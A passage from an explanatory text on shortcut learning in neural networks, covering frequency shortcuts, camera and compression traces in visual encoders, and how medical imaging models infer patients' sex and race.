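This is a good argument against treating non-robust features as hidden knowledge about cats and dogs, but a weaker argument that they are unreal. The features in the test came from supervised networks, so networks trained in other ways were less likely to learn them and may have non-robust features of their own. Li and colleagues found that networks trained without labels on the supposedly robust images were also easy to fool. Under any definition of "real", a supervised classifier still relies on the patterns,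 and they help it on photographs like those it was trained on.

### Shortcuts made of frequencies

The relabelling experiment is evidence that faint predictive patterns exist, but it does not identify them. Researchers can look for them by treating an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up the fine detail. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave, and an experimenter can then remove some waves and rebuild the image from the rest. According to Communications of the ACM, Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that networks performed worse without the high-frequency waves.

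In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) asked which frequencies a network relies on for each class. They began with artificial images in four classes and restricted one class to a single band of frequencies. Networks learned to recognise that class first, whether its band was the lowest or the highest. A classification network therefore first learns whichever frequencies best distinguish a class in its training data, and has no fixed preference for coarse or fine patterns.

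They then turned to ten ImageNet classes and devised a way to find the frequencies that matter. They removed one frequency from all colour channels of every image in a class and recorded how much the trained network's loss rose. They repeated this for every frequency and ranked the frequencies by the increase. They then filtered all the test images to keep only the top 5% of frequencies for one class, and counted how many images of that class the network still recognised and how many images of other classes it now mistook for that class. If both counts are high, these frequencies are enough to make the network choose that class whatever the picture shows, and Wang and colleagues call them a *frequency shortcut*.

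Zebras were the clearest case for a standard convolutional network. Given only 5% of the frequencies, the network still recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also labelled 11.8% of the other images as zebras, compared with 0.2% before filtering. It recognised 54% of the container ships and labelled 18.9% of the other images as container ships. The shortcuts also transferred between networks. A vision transformer recognised 92% of the container ships from frequencies that Wang and colleagues had selected using a different network, and it mistook about a quarter of the other images for container ships.

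The method uses pictures stripped of 95% of their frequencies, which look unlike anything in the training data. A network may tend to give one particular answer to any unfamiliar picture, and this would also raise the number of pictures wrongly classified as zebras. Because the method removes one frequency at a time, it could also miss groups of frequencies that matter only in combination.

More natural tests with the zebra class support the main finding. The network classified a photograph of a person in zebra-striped clothes as a zebra with over 99% confidence, and a horse as an ox. It also classified a blend of the two pictures that was 60% horse as a zebra, with 97% confidence.

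Common remedies had mixed effects. *Data augmentation* alters training images at random so that a network cannot depend on the details that vary. One popular recipe weakened the shortcuts for both zebras and ships, while another weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the ship one. When Wang and colleagues replaced the textures of the training images with those of paintings, to encourage the network to use shape, a new shortcut appeared for Siamese cats. The network then recognised 98% of the cats from their 5% of frequencies, but also mislabelled 55% of other images as Siamese cats.

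A new test set does not always expose a shortcut. Wang and colleagues collected paintings, sketches, toys and other depictions of related classes, such as fishing boats in place of container ships. The network scored above its average on the boats, probably because their texture is similar to that of the ships, so the shortcut still worked. It almost never classified horses as zebras. The experimenters count this as a failure to learn the animal's shape, which is an odd standard because calling a horse a zebra is also a mistake.

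People can easily see some of these patterns, such as zebra stripes. But they could hardly sort pictures by several hundred scattered frequencies, or notice that a network was doing so. Someone with the right software can apply the list of frequencies exactly, so it falls between the invisible cues and the unwieldy ones.

### Traces of the camera and the file

Each step in taking and processing a photograph can also leave a faint pattern in its pixels, called an *acquisition or processing trace*. The lens and sensor affect fine detail and noise. Most photographs are then saved as JPEG files, which discard detail to save space. The *quality* setting controls how much detail is discarded, and another setting, *chroma subsampling*, controls whether the file stores colour at full or reduced resolution. Websites may also resize or sharpen the picture.

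In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in 47 encoders. An encoder is a network that converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which engineers can use for many tasks. Some of the encoders were trained on labelled images, some on images alone ("self-supervised" training), and some, including OpenAI's CLIP, on images paired with captions.

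To test for processing traces, Ramos and colleagues recompressed, sharpened or resized ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen settings. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose only input is the embedding, to identify the setting. With the best caption-trained encoders, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for each type of processing, compared with 17% by guessing for compression and 33% for sharpening and resizing. The traces were weakest in the self-supervised encoders.

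Camera traces are harder to test, because a picture's subject can reveal the equipment. Someone who photographs birds, for example, probably owns a long lens. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, along with the camera's own record of its make and settings, and put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set. They also covered the central 95% of every image, which left the encoders unable to recognise the subject. From the remaining border, the probe identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera with over 20% accuracy for every caption-trained encoder, and over 30% for a few, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy was higher without the mask, which suggests that subject and camera are correlated in ordinary photographs.

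Ramos and colleagues also tested whether these traces affect answers, since a trace can be present in an embedding without affecting any. They classified each test image by a vote among its nearest neighbours, the training images with the most similar embeddings. In one arrangement, training images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image and all other classes had a different one. In the opposite arrangement, only the wrong classes shared the test image's setting. The pictures had the same content in both cases, so an encoder unaffected by compression would give the same accuracy. Accuracy differed considerably for many encoders, most of all for the caption-trained ones. JPEG settings had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing.

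Both arrangements are extreme, since they require a separate training set for every test image. When the experimenters assigned processing settings at random, accuracy was only slightly lower than with uniform processing. Mixed settings therefore do little harm unless they correlate with the class.

For the most natural experiment, the team took 730 pairs of photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, once through a modern smartphone and once through an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each encoder had to find its partner in a collection. All of the encoders did worse when the other pictures in the collection came from the same type of camera as the given photograph. One encoder fell from near-perfect retrieval to below 85%, because it sometimes ranked a photograph of a different object, taken with the same type of camera, above the partner taken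 with the other type.

### A shortcut with adjustable strength

Ramos and colleagues could not say for certain why encoders pick up these traces. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the cause is ordinary shortcut learning. If pictures of some subjects tend to come from certain cameras or pass through certain software, the traces help to predict the label or caption. Stojnić and colleagues tested this explanation with three measures.

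*Metadata prediction* is the accuracy of a linear probe that identifies the camera or processing setting from the embedding. It measures encoding. *Semantic prediction* is the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on the ordinary task of naming what the picture shows. *Distraction* measures use. For processing traces, it is the gap in accuracy between the two arrangements described above:

distraction = |A(correct class shares the setting) − A(wrong classes share the setting)|

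For cameras, the score is the corresponding gap in the paired-photograph test between collections from the same type of camera as the query and collections from the other type. An encoder unaffected by the traces would score 0 on both.

Stojnić and colleagues first confirmed that real training sets contain such correlations. They measured the association between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. The association was 0.047 in the standard ImageNet set of 1,000 classes and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000. Networks trained on the larger set were consistently more sensitive to the traces, but the two sets differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the stronger association caused the greater sensitivity.

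The main experiment changed only the compression. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 JPEG settings, from 11 quality levels and two ways of storing colour, and randomly assigned one to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0, the setting carried no information about the class. At p = 100%, it reliably narrowed the class down to about 45 possibilities, the number of classes that shared each setting.

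They trained a separate network at each of seven strengths. As p rose, the probe identified the JPEG setting from the networks' embeddings more accurately, and distraction rose too. This dose-response relationship, in which a larger dose of the supposed cause produces a larger effect, is much better evidence than the comparison between the two ImageNet sets. At p = 0 the probe did little better than guessing. A network trained on unmodified ImageNet scored above that but below the networks with p at 20% or more, which suggests that the natural correlation is real but fairly weak.

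Strong correlations also significantly reduced the accuracy of semantic prediction on normal test photographs, though weak ones did no noticeable harm. When the experimenters compressed the test photographs by the same rule as the training images, accuracy rose with p. An engineer who tested the network on held-out training data would therefore have seen it improve while it got worse at recognising objects in other photographs.

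Most surprisingly, as the link between JPEG settings and classes grew stronger, it also became easier to tell from the embeddings things that the team had not manipulated: how much an image had been resized, which manufacturer made the camera and how wide the lens aperture was. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the network learns to rely on a broad class of low-level traces. Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. Cameras compress their own photographs, so a network that is good at recognising compression may also be better at telling manufacturers apart, though this would less easily explain the result for resizing. The main pattern also held with two vision transformers and when the team tied classes to 13 degrees of resizing instead of JPEG settings.

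Stojnić and colleagues examined the networks layer by layer and found that the difference arises in the later layers. All the networks encoded the traces strongly after the second of five blocks of layers. The later blocks discarded much of this information in a network trained on normal ImageNet, but kept it and made it even easier to read in a network trained with a strong correlation. The same happened with the resizing traces, even though these had never been tied to a class.

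To test camera traces, the team turned to LAION, a huge collection of images and captions from the web. About 40 million images in the version they used still had the camera's record attached. Software grouped the captions into 6,238 topics, and many of these went with particular settings. Pictures of football, for example, tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The team built three training sets of 6.4 million images each:

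- The *baseline* set was a random sample, with a Cramér's V of 0.255 between topic and camera settings.
- For the *stronger* set they took each combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity, and kept only images from its 40 most frequent topics. This raised the association to 0.396.
- For the *weaker* set they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered it to 0.166.

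They then trained networks on each set to match images with captions, as CLIP does. The stronger set consistently produced more distraction, and the weaker set usually produced less. Semantic prediction was best after training on the weaker set and worst after training on the stronger one. Metadata prediction followed no clear pattern, so it would have been a poor guide to how much the camera affected the answers.

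The LAION evidence is less well controlled than the JPEG evidence, because choosing photographs by topic and camera changes which pictures the network receives, while recompressing a photograph leaves its subject unchanged. Topics that were common in one set were generally common in the others, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The three sets have the advantage that all their correlations already existed on the web.

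A compression trace that correlates with a class also fits the formal definition of a non-robust feature, provided that recompressing the picture counts as a small enough alteration. None of these experiments measured how much of the accuracy in the relabelling experiment came from such traces. Compression traces are easier to investigate than the other patterns that Ilyas and colleagues exploited, because somebody who suspects them can name the compression setting, change it and observe the effect. The other patterns often have no such setting.

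### Making a network less sensitive to traces

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies on networks with no artificial correlations. The first was to augment the training images by randomly changing their colours, turning some grey and blurring some. Blurring alone reduced sensitivity to processing traces but did little about camera traces, while the three together clearly reduced both. Ramos and colleagues had earlier found that similar augmentations made a caption-trained encoder less sensitive. This fits the low sensitivity of self-supervised encoders, which are usually trained with heavy augmentation. Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's SigLIP is trained without heavy augmentation and still encodes JPEG traces less than other caption-trained encoders do.

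The second remedy works on a finished encoder and uses a form of adversarial training that targets traces instead of pixel alterations. Stojnić and colleagues add one linear layer after the encoder and train it against a classifier. First the classifier learns to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output. Then the layer learns to make every setting look equally likely to the classifier, to push apart images that share a setting, and to keep its output close to the original embedding. The two steps alternate ten times.

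For a standard network trained on ImageNet, the results were as follows. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Measure | No remedy | Augmentation | Added layer | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the JPEG setting | 37.3 | 30.7 | 31.2 | 24.7 | 16.7 |
| Identifying the amount of resizing | 63.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 46.9 | 33.3 |
| Identifying the camera manufacturer | 23.8 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 11.1 |
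| Distraction by JPEG setting | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | – |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | – |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 | – |
| Semantic prediction | 78.2 | 77.3 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 0.1 |

The added layer was given only JPEG settings, but it also reduced distraction by resizing and by camera type. Earlier work on visible shortcuts had instead found that suppressing one tended to strengthen another. With both remedies, distraction by JPEG settings almost disappeared. The probe could still identify the setting more often than chance, so the network had kept some of the information but largely stopped using it.

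Ordinary accuracy fell by 1.7 points. On several widely used encoders, the added layer left ordinary accuracy unchanged or improved it slightly. It often improved results on unusual images such as sketches, especially for the encoders that had been most sensitive to traces, but it sometimes worsened them for less sensitive encoders such as Meta's DINOv2. Augmentation raised a standard network's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% and on artistic depictions from 34.5% to 37.7%. It is hard to attribute all of these gains to the weaker traces, because the network was trained partly on grey and blurred pictures, which resemble sketches.

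### Detecting generated images

A detector of AI-generated pictures needs the information that these remedies remove. Frozen CLIP embeddings were already known to work well for this purpose, and Stojnić and colleagues suspected that sensitivity to traces was part of the reason. They used each network from the JPEG experiment to classify pictures as real or generated, giving each picture the label of its nearest neighbour. The network trained on unmodified ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy over 19 test sets, where guessing would give 50%. Networks trained with a strong link between compression and class did noticeably better, even though the same training had made them worse at recognising objects.

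A network can pick up traces of image processing even from generated pictures, which no camera took and which an engineer can save with identical settings. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on pictures of the ImageNet classes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and gave every file the same high-quality compression. A probe still identified the JPEG setting of test images 29.9% of the time and the amount of resizing 61.6% of the time. Distraction was 2.0 points for JPEG settings and 6.1 for resizing, about as much as after training on real photographs. The most likely explanation is that the generator had learned to imitate the traces in its own training photographs, along with their tendency to appear with certain subjects.

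## What models read from medical images that clinicians cannot

Stojnić and colleagues could name the compression traces in their networks because they had put those traces in the training images. In medical imaging, researchers have often first found that a network predicts something about a patient that doctors cannot see in the picture, and then had to work out which cue it relies on. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, and a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans.

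The researchers trained most of these networks to predict sex or race, so the prediction is not a shortcut in itself. Their success shows that the images contain a cue experts had missed. A network trained to detect disease might rely on the same cue, but we would need separate evidence to show that it does.

Most of the studies measure success by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. When a network predicts sex, this is the probability that it gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's eye than to a randomly chosen woman's. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1.

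### Sex from a photograph of the retina

A fundus photograph is taken through the pupil and shows the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its main landmarks are the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the blood vessels that branch out from the disc; and the macula, the area of sharpest vision, with the fovea at its centre.

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) tried to estimate the risk of heart disease from photographs of the retina. They trained networks on images from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups: 12,026 volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 999 American patients, most of whom had diabetes. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups. In the British group, their estimates of age were off by 3.3 years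 on average, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. Other predictions were much weaker. For body-mass index, the average error was 3.29, hardly better than the 3.62 from always guessing the average.

The team made heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. Ophthalmologists examined the maps for 100 photographs without knowing which prediction each map was for. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc. This evidence is indirect, because the maps came from smaller and less accurate networks than the ones that scored 0.97. The maps also don't show whether the disc's size, colour, edge or something else matters.

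Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) showed in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that clinicians could get a similar result without writing code. They gave 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to Google's automated training service, and the resulting network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. Its accuracy was 78.6% on 252 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Among these patients, it was 85.4% for eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4% for eyes with foveal disease.

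Korot and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the network relies on the fovea. It could also mean that the network does badly on diseased eyes in general, since it learned from mostly healthy volunteers. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), Munk, Kurmann and colleagues trained and tested networks on a mixed population of eye patients and obtained an AUC of only 0.80 for predicting sex.

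The network in the Korot study also correctly classified 77.0% of 714 photographs that retina specialists had rejected as too poor to grade. Korot and colleagues suggest that it responds to pixel-to-pixel variations in brightness that people probably cannot distinguish.

The cue to a person's sex is probably in the eye rather than the camera. UK Biobank photographed everyone with the same model of camera, so differences in equipment are unlikely to reveal sex. Independent measurements also point to anatomical differences. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to scan the retina in depth. *Sex-related difference in the retinal structure of young adults* notes that early OCT studies found thicker retinas in men, though later ones disagree about which layers differ. Munk and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.90 when predicting sex from three-dimensional OCT scans, higher than from photographs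 of the same kind of patients.

People can describe some of the differences between male and female retinas. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises earlier work by the same group, which combined measurements eye doctors already knew how to make. In young adults, women's retinas were brighter in green and blue, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. Together the measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. However, the sample was small (111 photographs, according to Korot and colleagues), and the result doesn't show whether a network uses the same features.

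### Teaching ophthalmologists to see the difference

Korot and colleagues wrote that retina specialists cannot readily tell sex from retinal photographs, but they did not test any specialists. Ipek Oruc's group at the University of British Columbia did, in a four-step study that first used a network to look for differences that could be taught (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*).

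1. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was 0.73 on new photographs from a Vancouver hospital and 0.66 on new ones from a public collection. An otherwise identical network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.
2. They studied heat maps of the network's decisions and used software to alter photographs until the network's "male" or "female" response grew stronger. The more "male" versions gained tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. From this the team wrote down 14 hypotheses about measurable differences, such as "the optic disc is larger in men".
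3. They measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs. Nine differed significantly in the expected direction.
4. They measured those nine in another 400 photographs and corrected for having run several tests. Five differences remained.

Men's retinal vessels had more branches and junctions and a greater total length. They also covered more of the upper quadrant of the retina nearest the temple. The area around the optic disc was darker in men.

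The first sample, of 100 photographs, greatly exaggerated the differences. The effect size (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within a group) for the number of vessel branches was 1.07 in that sample but only 0.27 in the sample of 400. In the larger sample, men averaged about 351 branches and women 335, with a spread of around 60 in each group. The difference in optic disc size, which had looked like one of the clearest findings, disappeared. Heat maps and altered images were useful here as a source of guesses, but most of those guesses turned out to be wrong or unproven.

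In the human test, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images saw 100 pairs of photographs, each with one man's eye and one woman's. They had to pick the man's eye, with no time limit. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%. Neither result was distinguishable from guessing.

Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training. A short presentation described and illustrated the differences, and 50 practice pairs followed, with the correct answer shown each time. On a second test without feedback, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%. The ophthalmologists' experience with retinas gave them no advantage before or after training.

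Before training, people had overlooked at least part of the cue and might have concluded that it was invisible. In the chick-sexing experiment, people without instruction had overlooked the bead in the same way, a comparison that Delavari and colleagues also make.

The participants' training included pictures and labelled practice, so it does not meet the strict standard for a description in words. A rough calculation suggests that the practice mattered. Given the effect size in the 400 photographs, someone who counted vessel junctions perfectly and always chose the eye with more of them would be right about 58% of the time. Treating all five differences as independent raises this to about 65%, which is generous because four of the five describe the same vessels and must overlap a good deal. The participants did slightly better than 65%. They may have learned something else from the practice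 pairs, or the test photographs may have been easier than average.

AUC measures how often a classifier would rank the man's eye above the woman's in such a pair, so a score of 66% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66. This is close to the team's network, which had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned everything the team had extracted from the network. However, people and the network could reach similar scores using different cues, and the researchers did not report whether both made mistakes on the same eyes.

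The gap is much larger between these scores and the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues obtained after training on about 540 times as many photographs. Nobody in these studies has explained this gap. The larger network may combine many small differences, which would make the cue unwieldy to describe, or it may use differences too faint to see.

In the group's next study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to infer sex from photographs of eyes damaged by diabetes. They selected 2,967 photographs so that the men and women had similar ages, ethnicities, blood sugar and severity of disease, which makes it harder for a network to infer sex from any of these. One network reached an AUC of 0.72, and another, first trained on healthy eyes, reached 0.75. Heat maps highlighted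 the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, whereas in healthy eyes they had highlighted much the same regions in both sexes.

The team suggests that diabetes may damage different parts of the retina in men and women. If so, a cue with no medical use would have led to a question worth investigating. This is still a hypothesis, because the maps show which parts of the image the network used but don't identify any lesion, and most of the earlier study's guesses from similar maps did not hold up.

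### Race from X-rays and scans

Poplin and colleagues' retinal networks could also infer ethnicity fairly well, but that finding received less attention than a later one about X-rays. Radiologists had generally assumed that X-rays reveal nothing about a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on nine image collections. They used patients' self-reported race and treated it as a social category rather than a biological one.

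The three largest collections, from hospitals in Boston, at Stanford and at Emory University in Atlanta, contain about 680,000 chest X-rays of 209,000 patients. Networks trained to distinguish Asian, Black and White patients had AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on. When the researchers tested each network on the other two collections, the AUCs were still between 0.91 and 0.98, much higher than they should have been if the networks had relied on practices specific to one hospital.

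Results were similar when models had to tell Black patients from White ones in other types of image. On chest CT scans, which combine many X-ray slices into a three-dimensional picture, the AUC was 0.96 for new patients from the same collection and 0.87 and 0.90 for patients from two others. It was about 0.9 for neck and hand X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

The study did not measure how well radiologists could do the same task. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) later compared radiologists directly with a leading general-purpose model for chest X-rays. It found that the model encoded race and other demographic information to a significantly greater degree than board-certified radiologists could recognise it. The model was developed to diagnose disease, so race information also appears in networks that researchers have not trained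 to look for it.

### Tests of the obvious explanations

Race might be predictable from medical images because it correlates with something visible, such as heavier build, denser breasts or a higher rate of heart disease. Epidemiologists call such a third factor a *confounder*. Gichoya and colleagues first checked how well the likely confounders could predict race without any image.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
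|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

They then held some of these factors roughly constant. Within groups of patients of similar body-mass index, the image networks still had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the AUCs were 0.91 to 0.95, and performance differed little between men and women or between age groups.

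These tests are strong evidence that no single listed factor is the whole explanation, but they are weaker evidence against a mixture. A yes-or-no disease label does not record how severe the disease is, and body-mass index does not record where a person carries fat or muscle, while an X-ray may show both. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75, so disease may contribute more than the other tests suggest. However, balancing the data could also have left fewer images to learn from.

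Bone density was another possible cue, because Black Americans have denser bones on average than White Americans. Bone is the brightest part of an X-ray, so the researchers cut off the brightest pixel values. The AUC remained around 0.95, though they could not rule out that some bone was still visible.

The information about race was also spread across the image. The researchers divided the X-ray into a three-by-three grid and found that removing any one square made little difference. In most cases, a single square was enough to predict race almost as well as the full image. Networks did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible, but they did best with the full image. When the team covered the areas that heat maps had marked as important, the AUC dropped but stayed at 0.67 or above. The areas marked on a heat map can evidently contribute to a network's prediction without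 being its only basis.

In some experiments, the researchers filtered the images until people could not recognise anything in them. As in the work on frequency shortcuts, they kept either the low frequencies (a low-pass filter) or the high ones (a high-pass filter). Networks trained on low-pass images predicted race well until the images were badly blurred. Networks trained on high-pass images still predicted it well after every recognisable structure had gone. The radiologists on the team could not tell that some of these images were X-rays.

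The study also tested smaller versions of the images. Its preprint, *Reading Race* (2021), lists twelve sizes, from 512 by 512 pixels to 4 by 4. The AUC for predicting race was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 and larger, and prediction was still slightly better than chance at 4 by 4. The AUC was 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones.

No inspector could describe a cue from this evidence, because the race information is present in most regions of the medical images and at most frequencies, and several cues may each carry part of it. Gichoya and colleagues therefore doubt that engineers could remove the information by filtering or masking the images.

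A signal spread so widely could come from the body, such as from average differences in tissue composition. It could also come from how staff take and process the image, since changing the exposure or contrast affects every pixel. The filtering experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

### The body or the machine

Gichoya and colleagues argue against the second possibility. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still recognised race. A network tested on photographs of X-rays also recognised it, although less accurately. They add that in two of the large collections, all patients went through the same process in the same locations, "presumably independently of race".

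Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, questions that presumption by tracing part of the race signal in chest X-rays to the settings used to acquire the images. Staff vary the settings on a single machine, partly according to the patient and the circumstances. If one group of patients were more often X-rayed lying in bed, for example, their images would differ systematically from other patients' even within one hospital. A model's success at other hospitals would not rule out this explanation if those hospitals treated patients unequally in similar ways.

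Lotter also found that adjusting for these differences reduced underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely reporting that a patient is healthy, which can leave a sick person without treatment. Earlier work had found that chest X-ray models made this error more often for Black patients and for women. The reduction is better evidence than a drop in race prediction alone, because it means that acquisition differences affected errors on a real medical task. It does not show that acquisition differences explain most of the race signal, and Lotter attributes only part of the signal to them.

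Information about the body and information about the machine can also overlap. A larger patient may need a higher exposure, so the exposure setting can carry information about the patient's size. Adjusting for exposure would then remove some of that information too.

Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. A network trained at Stanford predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93 on new Stanford patients and 0.85 at Cedars-Sinai. For race, its AUCs were 0.71 to 0.74 at Stanford and 0.63 to 0.71 at Cedars-Sinai. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart had AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.60 for race. It had about 151,000 training videos, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the low AUCs.

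Duffy and colleagues then examined how a confounder could make a network appear to recognise race. They built training sets in which sex was correlated with race to varying degrees. At a bias of 80%, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the other patients were women. With the sexes balanced, the AUC for recognising White patients was 0.57. As the bias approached 100%, this AUC rose towards 0.84, the AUC for recognising sex. At 100%, the two tasks are identical, because every White patient is a man and every other patient is a woman. A network can then score well on "race" by recognising sex alone, provided that the test patients have the same imbalance.

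When the team tied race to sex in the training data, the AUC for sex stayed at 0.81 to 0.83, so the reverse effect did not occur. This suggests that the network got little usable information from race itself. The team found a similar pattern with age instead of sex.

This clearly shows that a confounder can be enough, but the artificial imbalance was far larger than the natural one. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of White patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, and balancing the sexes lowered the AUC only from 0.59 to 0.57. Other illnesses are a better candidate for the real confounder. For example, the hospital's records listed chronic kidney disease for 41% of Black patients and 25% of White patients. A simple statistical model that used only the recorded illnesses distinguished White patients from others with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the networks did.

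The same comparison gives a very different result for chest X-rays, where the recorded confounders reached 0.65 and the images about 0.98. The recorded confounders therefore leave much of the signal unexplained. If illness and body build do explain it, X-rays must show them in far more detail than the records do. Duffy and colleagues say they cannot generalise from ultrasound to other types of image. Their results and those of Gichoya and colleagues can both be correct, since a heart ultrasound may contain less information about race than a chest X-ray.

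Gichoya and colleagues discuss one conflicting result for chest X-rays, a network with an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 patients. They suspect the training method caused the low score, because only the network's final layers were trained on those patients. The retinal studies also show that performance can depend heavily on the number of training images, so a low score from a small dataset is weak evidence that a signal is absent.

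Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the signal for race might lie in the number of pixels at each brightness, regardless of their position. These counts contain no recognisable anatomy and would stay the same if the pixels were shuffled. Finding the signal there would not settle the dispute, because both the patient's tissue density and the machine's settings affect pixel brightness.

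In a deliberately absurd example of how far a prediction can mislead, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks that could predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. Diet varies with sex, age and region, and region may determine which clinic and which machine took the picture. A network that detects any of these will predict diet better than chance, even if the knee itself shows no trace of diet. If the label had been a disease, the same result might have looked like the discovery of a new medical sign.

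This warning applies more strongly to race in X-rays than to sex in the retina. Researchers have found measurable differences between male and female retinal vessels that also appear in new patients, and cameras are an unlikely source of them. For race, researchers have ruled out several simple explanations but have not identified a bodily feature that explains how models predict it from X-rays. Both Gichoya's and Duffy's teams warn against treating race as a biological category. A high AUC does not justify doing so, because inequalities in health, work or medical care could also leave differences in an image.

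Recent work has begun to study what weakens the signal. *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reported that image augmentation made race and other demographics harder to detect from medical images and improved fairness. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) examines how preparing chest X-rays before training affects the race information that diagnostic models encode. The augmentation result would fit a signal left by the way the images were acquired, because random changes to training images also made ordinary photo encoders less sensitive to cameras and compression. It would equally fit a faint bodily difference in texture or brightness, which the same changes could hide.

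## When relying on such a cue does harm and when it does not

A diagnostic network can contain information about a patient's race without giving worse diagnoses because of it. For harm to result, the diagnoses would have to depend on that information, and the dependence would have to make them worse for some patients.

### Encoded, used and harmful

A network *encodes* a cue if someone can recover the cue from its internal activations, for instance with a linear probe. It *uses* the cue if changing the cue changes its output. Using the cue does *harm* if the network's answers are worse, in all cases or only in some group of them, than if it relied on the intended feature.

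A network can encode a cue and make little or no use of it. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs. The networks learned from photoacoustic tomography images of the calf, which are made by sending light into the body and recording the sound that comes back. In one version, the disease was equally common in men and women. When the researchers froze these networks and retrained only the last layer to predict sex, the AUC was 0.74, almost as high as the 0.75 for networks trained to predict sex from the start.

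The original networks nevertheless diagnosed the disease about equally well whether it was equally common in male and female test patients or much more common in the men. If the networks had treated being male as a sign of disease, they should have scored higher as the imbalance grew. The study had only 147 participants, so it could have missed a slight dependence on sex.

Relying on an unexpected cue is sometimes desirable, as when a detector of generated pictures uses the traces that cameras leave in photos. Working through a simple case can help show when it does harm.

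### A calculation with two cues

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a disease, and that a classifier can use two cues in their X-rays. A shadow in the lung, the intended feature, agrees with the correct label for 85% of patients. A faint trace from the scanner agrees with it for 95%, because staff use one scanner mostly for sick patients. Both rates are the same for sick and healthy patients. The cues are also independent given the label, so within each group the shadow is equally likely to mislead whether or not the trace does.

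The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and grows as p approaches 1. For a yes-or-no label y and two cues s and u that are independent given the label, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, prove that

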